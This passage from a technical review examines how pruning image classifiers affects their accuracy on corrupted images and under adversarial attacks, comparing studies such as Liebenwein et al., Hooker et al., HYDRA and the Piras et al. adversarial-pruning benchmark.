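The standard test set of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which contains altered copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2024) describes its 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which make 75 altered copies of each photograph. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same with CIFAR-10's 10,000 small test images.

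Other test sets use new photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes, chosen because standard classifiers got them wrong. ObjectNet, according to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), contains images with controlled changes in an object's pose, background and viewpoint.

Both models should receive the same image files, resized and normalized in the same way, and neither should be trained further before the test. For ImageNet-A, *TailProp* (2026) describes using the finished ImageNet classifier, keeping the normalization from the clean test, and matching the 200 classes to the corresponding ImageNet class numbers.

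Recording results at each severity is useful because a test that uses only mild corruption can miss a difference between two compressed models. *Later Is Better* (2026) compares two schedules for dropping image patches in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which saves computation without removing any weights. With the simpler schedule, average accuracy fell from 79.4% on clean images to 59.1% at severity 3 and 38.0% at severity 5. The gap between the schedules grew from 0.28 points on clean images to 1.17 at severity 5.

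The paired tests from the previous section work here too, but the 75 altered copies of a photograph are not independent items, because a picture that is hard to recognise when blurred is probably also hard to recognise in fog. An engineer can test each corruption separately, or average the results for each photograph before comparing the models.

### Excess error and prune potential

Nearly every classifier makes more mistakes on corrupted images, so a high error rate on ImageNet-C doesn't by itself count against pruning. Liebenwein and colleagues separate the two effects with a quantity they call excess error, which is a model's error on shifted data minus its error on clean data:

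$$e(f) = \text{Err}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \text{Err}_{\text{clean}}(f) .$$

The extra cost of pruning under shift is then $e(\text{pruned}) - e(\text{parent})$. For example:

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 8.0% | 20.0% | 12.0 points |
| Pruned model | 8.4% | 23.0% | 14.6 points |
| Difference | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

The pruned model makes three more mistakes per hundred corrupted images than the unpruned model. That increase is 2.6 percentage points larger than the 0.4 points an engineer would expect from the clean test.

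Excess error can mislead when reported alone. Suppose pruning lowers the clean error from 8% to 7% and leaves the corrupted error at 20%. Excess error then rises from 12 to 13 points, although the pruned model is no worse on either kind of image. Publishing all four error rates is safer.

Prune potential turns the question around and gives the highest sparsity at which the pruned network still performs about as well as its parent on data $D$:

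$$P(D) = \max\,\{\, s : \text{Err}_D(f_s) - \text{Err}_D(f_0) \le \delta \,\} .$$

Here $f_0$ is the parent, $f_s$ is the network pruned to sparsity $s$, and $\delta$ is the margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, the pruned model in the table passes on clean images, where it is 0.4 points worse, but fails on corrupted ones, where it is 3.0 points worse.

### How far nine networks could be pruned

Liebenwein and colleagues measured prune potential on nine networks, with a margin of 0.5 points. Six were CIFAR-10 classifiers, two were ImageNet classifiers, and the ninth, DeeplabV3, labels each pixel in photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. They pruned each network in rounds and repeated the full training schedule after every round. For shifted data, they used images corrupted at severity 3, CIFAR10.1 (a newly collected alternative to the CIFAR-10 test set), and ObjectNet.

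The study compared four pruning methods. Magnitude pruning and SiPP remove individual weights. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their absolute value, and SiPP ranks them by that value multiplied by the size of their input. The other two methods remove filters. One ranks filters by the sum of their absolute weights, and the other, PFP, ranks them by their largest estimated effect on the next layer.

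With magnitude pruning of individual weights, the prune potentials were:

| Network | Data | Clean | Shifted, average | Shifted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| DenseNet22 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
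| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |
| DeeplabV3 | Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0% |

On clean images, VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wide and fairly shallow ResNet, looked equally easy to prune. To stay within the margin on shifted images, VGG16's sparsity has to drop from 98.0% to 80.9% on average. That means keeping 19% of its weights instead of 2%, nearly ten times as many. WRN16-8 needs only about twice as many weights as on clean images.

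The worst-case column matters to anyone who needs the pruned model to perform about as well as its parent on every kind of corruption. It is zero for six of the nine networks, meaning that on at least one corruption no pruned version stayed within half a point of the parent. The hardest corruptions for ResNet-20 were Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, which all add random speckle, but its results under JPEG compression closely followed those on clean images.

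Liebenwein and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images. ResNet-20's prune potential fell rapidly from near its value on clean images to zero, at noise levels where a person could still easily recognise the pictures. The noise hardly affected the prune potential of WRN16-8, a wider and shallower network. The researchers suggest that wide layers spread the noise over more units and that a shallow network has fewer layers to amplify it.

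The paper describes both WRN16-8 and ResNet-101 as having weights to spare even under shift. The evidence for ResNet-101 is weaker, because its prune potential was zero in the worst case. Its average drop in potential from clean to shifted images, under five points, may also be an underestimate, because the researchers stopped pruning the ImageNet networks at around 80 to 90% sparsity to save computation. At 81.6% sparsity, ResNet-101 was still 0.7 points more accurate than its parent on clean images, so its clean potential is probably higher than reported and the drop larger.

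### How a two-point loss can become a large drop in potential

The excess errors from the same experiments look less alarming than these results. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned ResNet-20, removing weights added at most about two percentage points of error under shift, and removing filters added at most about three. Both findings are correct, and the margin explains most of the difference between them.

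Suppose a network is pruned to 85% sparsity with no change in clean accuracy, while its error on corrupted images rises in proportion to sparsity and ends two points above the parent's. The error on corrupted images crosses the half-point margin at about 21% sparsity, so the network's prune potential is at least 85% on clean images but only about 21% on corrupted ones. Yet at 85% sparsity, it misclassifies just two more corrupted images in every hundred than the parent does. With a two-point margin, the potential would reach 85% on both.

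Liebenwein and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 5 points on ResNet-20. Wider margins raised the potentials, but they still differed greatly between corruptions. An engineer can set the margin at the accuracy loss that would matter in use and report the excess error next to it.

Averaging also hides how uneven the damage is. An average of two added points could come from eight points on three kinds of noise and half a point on 12 other corruptions. A potential of 0% on a fifth of the corruptions and 83% on the rest averages 66%, close to ResNet-20's result.

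A half-point margin is close to the smallest difference that 10,000 test images can resolve. If a fifth of the answers on corrupted images flipped between the parent and the pruned model, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.45 points. Some potentials are therefore unreliable. DenseNet22's worst case of 24.9% had a standard deviation of 35 points over three repetitions. When the researchers pruned the network's filters based on the filters' weights, its potential was higher on shifted images (58.2%) than on clean ones (47.4%).

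### Pruned networks still resemble their parents

Liebenwein and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a pruned network might do worse on shifted images because retraining had turned it into a different classifier. In each of two experiments, they compared the original network with its pruned copies and with a separately trained, unpruned network of the same design.

In one experiment, researchers tested which pixels a network relies on. For each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 10% of the pixels remained. They then showed the masked images to the other networks. Pixels that were enough for the parent were also enough for its pruned copies, but not for the separately trained network. This was also true of corrupted images, but it did not hold at 98% sparsity, where the pruned ResNet-20 had also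 lost accuracy on clean images.

In the other experiment, they added random noise to 1,000 test images, repeated this 100 times, and counted how often two networks gave the same label. Pruned networks matched their parent's labels clearly more often than the separately trained network did, though agreement fell as sparsity rose.

High agreement with the parent doesn't guarantee that a pruned copy is robust. The copy can give the same label as its parent on most noisy images and still be several percentage points less accurate on them, if the parent's label is correct in most of the cases where they differ.

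### Removing weights or removing filters

Liebenwein and colleagues found that filter pruning gave lower prune potentials and more errors than weight pruning across all the corruptions they tested. Much of that disadvantage is already visible on clean images, where weight pruning could remove 85.8% of ResNet-18's parameters but filter pruning only 13.7%. The filter-pruning figure fell only slightly under shift, to 13.5%, but this doesn't indicate robustness because filter pruning could remove so little even on clean images.

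Filter pruning did not consistently lose more potential under shift than weight pruning did. On WRN16-8, potential fell by 10.5 points with filter pruning and 2.3 with weight pruning, but on ResNet-20 it fell by 9.7 with filter pruning and 18.2 with weight pruning. Comparing the two methods at equal sparsity also leaves out filter pruning's speed advantage.

### ImageNet-C results at 90% sparsity

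Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and reported the accuracy loss for each corruption relative to the unpruned networks. In their main text, the losses at 90% sparsity range from 7.73% for brightness to 40.11% for shot noise. But in their detailed results, the 40% loss is for impulse noise, the loss for shot noise is 29.71%, and the smallest loss is 7.50%, for elastic distortion.

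These are percentages of the unpruned accuracy, so they look large where that accuracy was low. Contrast changes cost fewer points than brightness changes (4.3 against 5.4) but a larger percentage (10.1% against 7.7%). The pruned networks had also lost 4.1 points on clean images. Subtracting this from each loss leaves the part that the clean test misses:

| Images | Unpruned accuracy | 90% sparsity | Points lost | Beyond the clean loss |
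|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 | – |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 60.6% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Pixelation | 57.3% | 51.3% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 50.4% | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 44.7% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.9% | 36.9% | 4.0 | −0.1 |
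| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 30.8% | 13.0 | 8.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 | 12.9 |

Pruning reduced accuracy by 8.5 to 12.9 points more on noisy images than on clean ones, depending on which of the three kinds of noise was added. On the other nine corruptions, the extra loss averaged only one point. Over all 12 corruptions it averaged 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 at 70% sparsity. The noise result agrees with the ResNet-20 experiments, although the two groups used different networks, data and pruning schedules.

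As with the class results of Hooker and colleagues, some of the additional loss may be typical of any weaker classifier. That objection applies less to the results of Liebenwein and colleagues, whose VGG16, pruned to about 98% sparsity, was one percentage point more accurate than the unpruned network on clean images but still fell outside the margin on some corruptions.

The ImageNet-A result calls for more caution because even the unpruned networks could barely classify these images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative loss of 60%, but this was a drop from only about 67 correct answers to 27 out of 7,500. Guessing at random among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. Top-5 accuracy, which fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, is better evidence, but ImageNet-A would be a more informative test if the unpruned networks were more accurate.

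### Confidence on corrupted images

A classifier usually outputs a probability for its answer, and a system may use that number to decide when to ask a person. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated: of the answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins and takes a weighted average of the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

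$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big| .$$

If a bin holds a tenth of the predictions, and their average confidence is 99% but only 94% of them are right, the bin adds half a percentage point to the calibration error.

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, measured calibration in VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They removed weights, filters or channels in steps of 10% up to 70%, then retrained each network for 40 passes over the data.

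Removing weights improved calibration at every sparsity. Removing filters or channels improved it or left it about the same up to 40 or 50% sparsity, and did little harm beyond that. Pruning didn't worsen calibration on corrupted images either, but at the highest severity of corruption, calibration error rose by more than 400% in both pruned and unpruned models. A confidence threshold chosen on clean images would therefore let through far more wrong answers on severely corrupted ones.

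Mitra and colleagues also measured accuracy on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions at each severity. Pruning did not visibly reduce accuracy in five of the six combinations of network and method. In the sixth, which used ResNet-164, accuracy began to fall when they removed about 60% of the network's channels.

Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier studies comes from how far the researchers pruned. Mitra and colleagues stopped at 70%. Liebenwein and colleagues' average potentials under shift were higher, at 77.9% for ResNet-110 and 80.9% for VGG16, so their results would also imply little average damage at 70%. Averaging over corruptions would also hide a loss confined to noise. The filter-pruning percentages apply only to selected layers, which in VGG16 were layer 1 and layers 8 to 13, so 70% overstates how much of the network was removed.

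### Later tests, including vision transformers

Several recent studies report little or no added damage at moderate sparsity. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, used mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption $c$, they added up the pruned model's error rates over the five severities and divided by the parent's:

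$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{pruned}}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{parent}}_{s,c}} .$$

The mCE is an average over 15 corruptions, and a value below 100 means that the pruned model makes fewer errors than its parent. On CIFAR-100-C, three networks pruned to 50% all scored 100 or less. On CIFAR-10-C, pruning alone had the lowest average mCE of the techniques tested, though the pruned MobileNetV2 scored 105.1.

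This is weaker evidence that pruning helps because the parent models were not very accurate (VGG-19 reached only 72% on CIFAR-10) and the compressed models received extra training that the parents didn't. MobileNetV2, pruned and then quantized with further training, had an mCE of 78.3, but its clean accuracy also rose from 90% to 94.3%. Its clean error fell by more than 40%, while its corrupted error fell by only about 22%. An unpruned copy with the same extra training would be a fairer baseline.

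In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers by magnitude, retraining after each round. They tested the pruned models on 17 sets of distorted images, including silhouettes, false colours and added noise. Accuracy generally fell as sparsity rose, and at high sparsity it fell further in the larger model of each type. ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes after rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but this irregular pattern may be due to chance. They reported raw accuracy on the distorted images, which doesn't separate the effect of the distortion from the general decline in accuracy.

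Vision transformers also lose clean accuracy at lower sparsity than ResNets do. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that DeiT-III, an ImageNet transformer, stayed within a few points of its unpruned parent at 70% sparsity but ended about 20 points below it at 90%, even after retraining. A drop that large is obvious from clean accuracy alone, so results from ResNets at 90% are little help in finding where hidden losses begin in a transformer.

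Removing whole layers from transformers has given more encouraging results. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed the layers that changed their inputs least and trained only a new final classifier. Two of their 12 downstream test sets involve a real shift between training and test images, which come from different regions of the world in the satellite set and from different instruments in the plankton set. Across all 12 sets, moderate pruning of two transformers, DINOv2 and SwinV2, kept accuracy within two points of the parent, a looser standard than Liebenwein and colleagues' half point. This result covers the 12 sets together, so it is only weak evidence about the two with a shift.

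*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports the effect of removing 90% of the channels in the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 88.23% to 87.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.77% to 61.23% on its corrupted version. The excess error calculated from these figures, which is the extra accuracy loss under corruption, is 0.8 points. The earlier layers stayed intact, so this is a much milder change than removing 90% of a whole network.

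### Does spare capacity serve unfamiliar inputs?

To explain the losses they found, Hooker and colleagues and Liebenwein and colleagues both suggest that a network needs only a few of its weights for typical images, while the rest help with rare and unfamiliar ones. If so, pruning removes capacity that the clean test hardly uses. Many of the PIEs described earlier are atypical images, and the added error grows with sparsity, both of which fit this explanation.

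However, the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. When Liebenwein and colleagues included some corruptions in training and retraining, ResNet-20's average potential on the other corruptions rose from 66.7% to 84.7%. With suitable training, about 15% of the weights were therefore enough to perform about as well as the parent on most corrupted images. The researchers conclude that both the pruned and the unpruned network have sufficient capacity, and that more weights help because they lead ordinary training to more robust solutions, even when robustness isn't an explicit goal.

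A network's size is also a poor predictor of how much pruning will harm it. ResNet-110 lost as much prune potential under shift as ResNet-20, and in Cassano and colleagues' tests the larger models declined more. The only evidence that WRN16-8 had more spare weights than VGG16 is that its drop was smaller, so explaining the smaller drop by spare weights is circular.

The data used for pruning may matter more than the lost capacity. Both groups pruned and retrained on clean images, so neither pruning nor retraining protected weights that mattered only on noisy images. This would explain why adding corrupted images to the training restored so much. It doesn't explain why noise did so much more damage than blur or fog, which were also absent from the standard training.

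Sparse networks can cope better with noise than dense ones. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained networks that were sparse from the start. At 50% sparsity, meaning half the usual weights, a ResNet-34 beat its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 corruptions. The gains in their experiments tended to be largest on noise, where Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks had lost most, though those networks were much sparser.

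## Testing a pruned network against adversarial attacks

Good results on corrupted images are weak evidence that a pruned network will withstand an attack, because fog and camera noise don't depend on the network, while an attacker looks for the small change that does the most harm to one particular network. An engineer who expects attacks therefore has to test for them separately.

### Attack budgets and robust accuracy

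An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so tests set a budget. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the image's colour values. The most common rule limits the largest single change:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon .$$

The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Another common rule limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

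Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the attacker's budget. Researchers cannot try every possible change, so they run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit. Counting only the correctly classified images that have a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer, gives a lower limit.

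The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the colour values. This gives the direction in which to move each one to increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, and trim any change that exceeds the budget.
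4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step and stops.

Adversarial training, the main defence, runs such an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) .$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change to image $x_i$, with label $y_i$, that most increases the loss. The network is then trained in the ordinary way on the altered images, which is the outer minimum.

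### Why a normally trained network has little to lose

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 normally on CIFAR-10. It classified 95.0% of clean images correctly, but 0% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained VGG-16 classified 82.7% of clean images correctly and 51.9% under attack.

A normally trained network scores about 0% at the standard attack budget of 8/255, and a pruned copy will too, so their equal scores don't show that pruning was harmless. A smaller budget can show a difference. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), a normally trained vision transformer kept 11.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Barsbey and colleagues therefore test normally trained networks at 2/255. An engineer can also measure the smallest input change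 that fools each network and compare the averages.

If the parent model never had adversarial training, the standard test is still useful for showing that the parent was already defenceless against attacks of this strength. Pruning therefore makes little difference to that risk.

### How weak attacks overstate robustness

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods that try to prune a network while keeping it robust. Researchers had tested only nine with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, needs no manual tuning and has become the standard test. They had tested the other 17 mainly with PGD, although a few of those methods are older than AutoAttack.

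Piras and colleagues compared published PGD scores on CIFAR-10 with their own AutoAttack scores. The published scores were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. The pruning method TwinRep, for example, had a published robust accuracy of 49.3% at 90% sparsity but scored 42.9% under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap, because Piras and colleagues pruned new networks with the original code and sometimes had to compare slightly different sparsities.

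Sehwag and colleagues ran both PGD and AutoAttack on the same networks, which is a cleaner comparison. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.3% for the unpruned VGG-16 and 44.8% for a 95%-sparse copy, which was 3.6 and 3.7 points lower than under PGD. PGD had overestimated the robustness of both networks by about the same amount, so the estimated loss from pruning hardly changed.

An engineer can't count on the two errors cancelling out. Some changes to a network make its gradients uninformative, which is called gradient masking. PGD then moves the colour values in useless directions and fails, even though harmful changes exist. Sehwag and colleagues cite a defence that switched off activations at random while the network ran. Its apparent robustness diminished once attackers adapted to it. AutoAttack reduces this risk because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Attacks also have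 to target the pruned network directly, since images designed to fool the original network may be less effective against the pruned one.

Testing at a single attack budget, or maximum change to the input, can also give a misleading ranking of pruning methods. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the size of the change for three of the best methods. HARP did best against small changes, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. Someone who tested only at 8/255, the standard budget, would have chosen FlyingBird without seeing that its lead was limited to that range.

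### Clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls

The re-evaluation by Piras and colleagues contains some of the clearest evidence that pruning can have a cost which test accuracy doesn't reveal. For five methods they give AutoAttack scores for the adversarially trained parent as well as the pruned network. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 95% of the weights removed, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy, parent → pruned | Robust accuracy, parent → pruned |
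|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 79.1% → 79.3% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% → 76.2% | 46.9% → 42.5% |
| HARP | 81.3% → 83.4% | 49.5% → 45.7% |
| PwoA | 81.3% → 82.6% | 49.5% → 41.3% |
| MAD | 80.3% → 70.7% | 43.5% → 39.0% |

With three of the five methods, the pruned network was more accurate than its parent on clean images but less accurate under attack. Removing filters with PwoA made the two accuracies diverge even more. At 75% sparsity, clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point, while accuracy under attack fell from 49.5% to 37.9%.

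Pruning may not be the only cause. Clean and robust accuracy tend to trade off, and further training can raise one at the expense of the other. PwoA retrains the pruned network partly by distillation from the unpruned parent, while HARP uses more adversarial training. The benchmark doesn't include an unpruned copy with the same extra training, so its results can't separate the effects of pruning from those of the extra training.

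Pruning sometimes increased robustness. Pruning a VGG-16 to 90% sparsity with HYDRA raised its robust accuracy from 42.8% to 43.8%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, HARP raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity but lowered it to 34.4% at 99%. Clean accuracy didn't reflect that drop, because at 99% sparsity it was 93.4%, the highest of the four figures for that network. Piras and colleagues place less weight on the SVHN results because they had to adapt several methods to the dataset and some networks failed to train.

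### HYDRA's learned scores

Magnitude pruning removes the same weights whether the aim is clean or robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues' method, HYDRA, instead learns its scores on attacked images. It looks for the mask $m$ that minimises the adversarial loss with only $k$ weights remaining:

$$\min_{m} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(w \odot m)\big] \quad \text{with } m_i \in \{0,1\},\ \textstyle\sum_i m_i \le k .$$

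A mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, so the method trains a score for each weight instead:

1. Train the parent adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a starting score in proportion to its value, scaled by the largest weight in its layer.
3. Attack a batch of training images, using only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values.
4. Adjust all the scores to reduce the loss on the attacked images, including the scores of weights that are currently left out. Repeat steps 3 and 4.
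5. Keep the highest-scoring weights in each layer and train them adversarially again.

Within each layer, the first mask is the same as in magnitude pruning, and later steps improve on it. At 99% sparsity, VGG-16 reached a robust accuracy of 41.7% on CIFAR-10 with these starting scores but only 36 to 37% with random ones. The method also needs far more data than the calibration sets used for language models contain. It gained little from a small number of images, and the gains became substantial only at around 5,000.

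Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with magnitude pruning, using adversarial training before and after both. The first number in each pair is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy under PGD:

| Network and data | Sparsity | Parent | Magnitude | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 82.7 / 51.9 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| | 95% | 82.7 / 51.9 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
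| | 99% | 82.7 / 51.9 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | 60.2 / 32.0 | 45.0 / 19.6 | 47.1 / 21.4 |
| | 99% | 60.2 / 32.0 | 24.8 / 9.8 | 31.5 / 13.0 |

The ImageNet tests used a perturbation budget of 4/255. Even with learned scores, the ResNet-50 lost a third of its robust accuracy at 95% sparsity. It also lost 13 points of clean accuracy, so its decline would have been clear without an adversarial test.

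### Do special criteria beat magnitude pruning?

Piras and colleagues found that the designers of complex methods rarely compared them with a simple criterion. They added two simple versions of magnitude pruning to their benchmark. One removes the same share of weights from every layer. The other uses LAMP, an inexpensive rule that gives each layer a different sparsity. Robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, was:

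| Method | How it chooses weights | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | smallest weights, equal share per layer | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Magnitude with LAMP | smallest weights, varying share | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| HYDRA | learned scores, equal share | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| HARP | learned scores and learned shares | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | smallest weights, pruned and regrown during training | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
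| TwinRep | smallest weights, after training that shrinks them | 42.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| RADMM | smallest weights, after training under a sparsity constraint | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | smallest weights, after solving a similar constraint | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| MAD | estimated effect on the adversarial loss | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |

Under a stronger attack, HYDRA still beat plain magnitude pruning by 3.7 to 8.8 points. Its lead over magnitude pruning with LAMP was smaller, at 1.2 to 2.5 points, except on VGG-16, where it was 2.5 to 4.8 points. Much of HYDRA's gain over plain magnitude pruning can therefore be had by changing how much is pruned from each layer, which takes little compute.

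The two strongest methods, HARP and FlyingBird, both adjust the sparsity of each layer, and Piras and colleagues suggest that this explains their lead. FlyingBird removes the smallest weights, but it beat HYDRA at every sparsity. The benchmark therefore doesn't support a general rule that keeping a network robust requires choosing weights by something other than their size. It also doesn't prove that adjusting each layer's sparsity explains the whole lead, because the methods also differ in their training.

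MAD did worse than magnitude pruning with LAMP at all three sparsities, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce MAD's published results, scoring about five points lower. An engineer who can run only a few experiments could reasonably start with magnitude pruning and LAMP, then check whether a learned method improves on it enough to justify the extra training.

Removing whole filters usually reduces robustness more than removing individual weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 41.6% with filter pruning and 45.4% with weight pruning. TwinRep was the exception on CIFAR-10, with 44.3% for filter pruning and 42.9% for weight pruning.

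### Evidence that moderate sparsity helps

Some early results, however, suggest that moderate pruning can improve robustness. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pruned two small digit classifiers and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, all normally trained. In each round, they removed the third of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, then retrained the network. Robustness rose at first, then fell once the networks became too sparse.

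A linear classifier shows why pruning could help. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. An attacker who may shift every input by $\epsilon$ can therefore change the score by $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, and each deleted weight takes a term out of this sum. But the distance between the score and the decision boundary, the margin, can shrink as well. The attacker has to shift each input by at least the margin divided by the sum:

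| | Margin | Sum of absolute weights | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Moderately pruned | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Heavily pruned | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, the answer is correct in all three rows, so clean accuracy would not show the loss in the last row. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments and warn that robustness can drop sharply before clean accuracy does, especially when measured by the smallest $\ell_2$ change that fools the network.

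They also tested two very sparse digit classifiers that other researchers had released:

| Network | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Average $\ell_2$ change needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, unpruned | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, 98.2% sparse | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, unpruned | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, 99.1% sparse | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-300-100 looks more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second. The first measure uses the fast gradient sign method, so the improvement might disappear under a stronger attack. Guo and colleagues' other test for $\ell_\infty$ budgets used a randomised version of the same method. Their $\ell_2$ evidence is stronger because it includes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches over many steps for a small harmful change.

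The theory for deeper networks shows that an upper bound on the network's sensitivity falls, on average, as more weights are set to zero. It assumes that the zeros are placed at random and leaves out retraining, so it doesn't describe the procedure used in the experiments.

### Does robustness fall faster than accuracy?

Sehwag and colleagues reached the less favourable conclusion that sparsity reduces robustness faster than clean accuracy. With 75% of its connections missing, a small VGG network kept 74% of its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while a normally trained version kept 92% of its clean accuracy.

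These networks were sparse from the start of training, so the result concerns how well a sparse network can learn to resist attacks, not the effect of pruning a finished network. The clean and robust figures also come from different networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially.

The results for pruned networks in the same study are more mixed and depend on whether losses are measured in points or percentages. Magnitude pruning to 99% lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy by 19.5 points and its robust accuracy by 17.8 points. These losses were 24% and 34% of the parent's scores, respectively. Robust accuracy starts lower, so a similar loss in points is a larger percentage, as with the corrupted images.

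The robustness gains that Guo and colleagues found are compatible with the losses in *HYDRA*. Guo and colleagues mostly studied networks without adversarial training, which had little robustness to begin with, and found their gains at moderate sparsity. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag and colleagues pruned networks that had learned to resist much larger attacks, and removed at least 90% of the weights in most tests. Neither result predicts how pruning will affect the kind of network used in the other study.

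### How concentrating a layer's strength helps an attacker

Barsbey and colleagues offer a theory of when compression should make a network easier to attack. It concerns how a layer's strength is distributed. For every weight matrix $W$ there is a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$, the factor by which the layer stretches an input in that direction. Two norms summarise these values:

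$$\lVert W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \lVert W \rVert_2 = \max_i \sigma_i .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert W \rVert_F$ measures the layer's overall strength. The spectral norm $\lVert W \rVert_2$ is the most that the layer can amplify any input. Two layers can have the same overall strength and very different maximum amplification:

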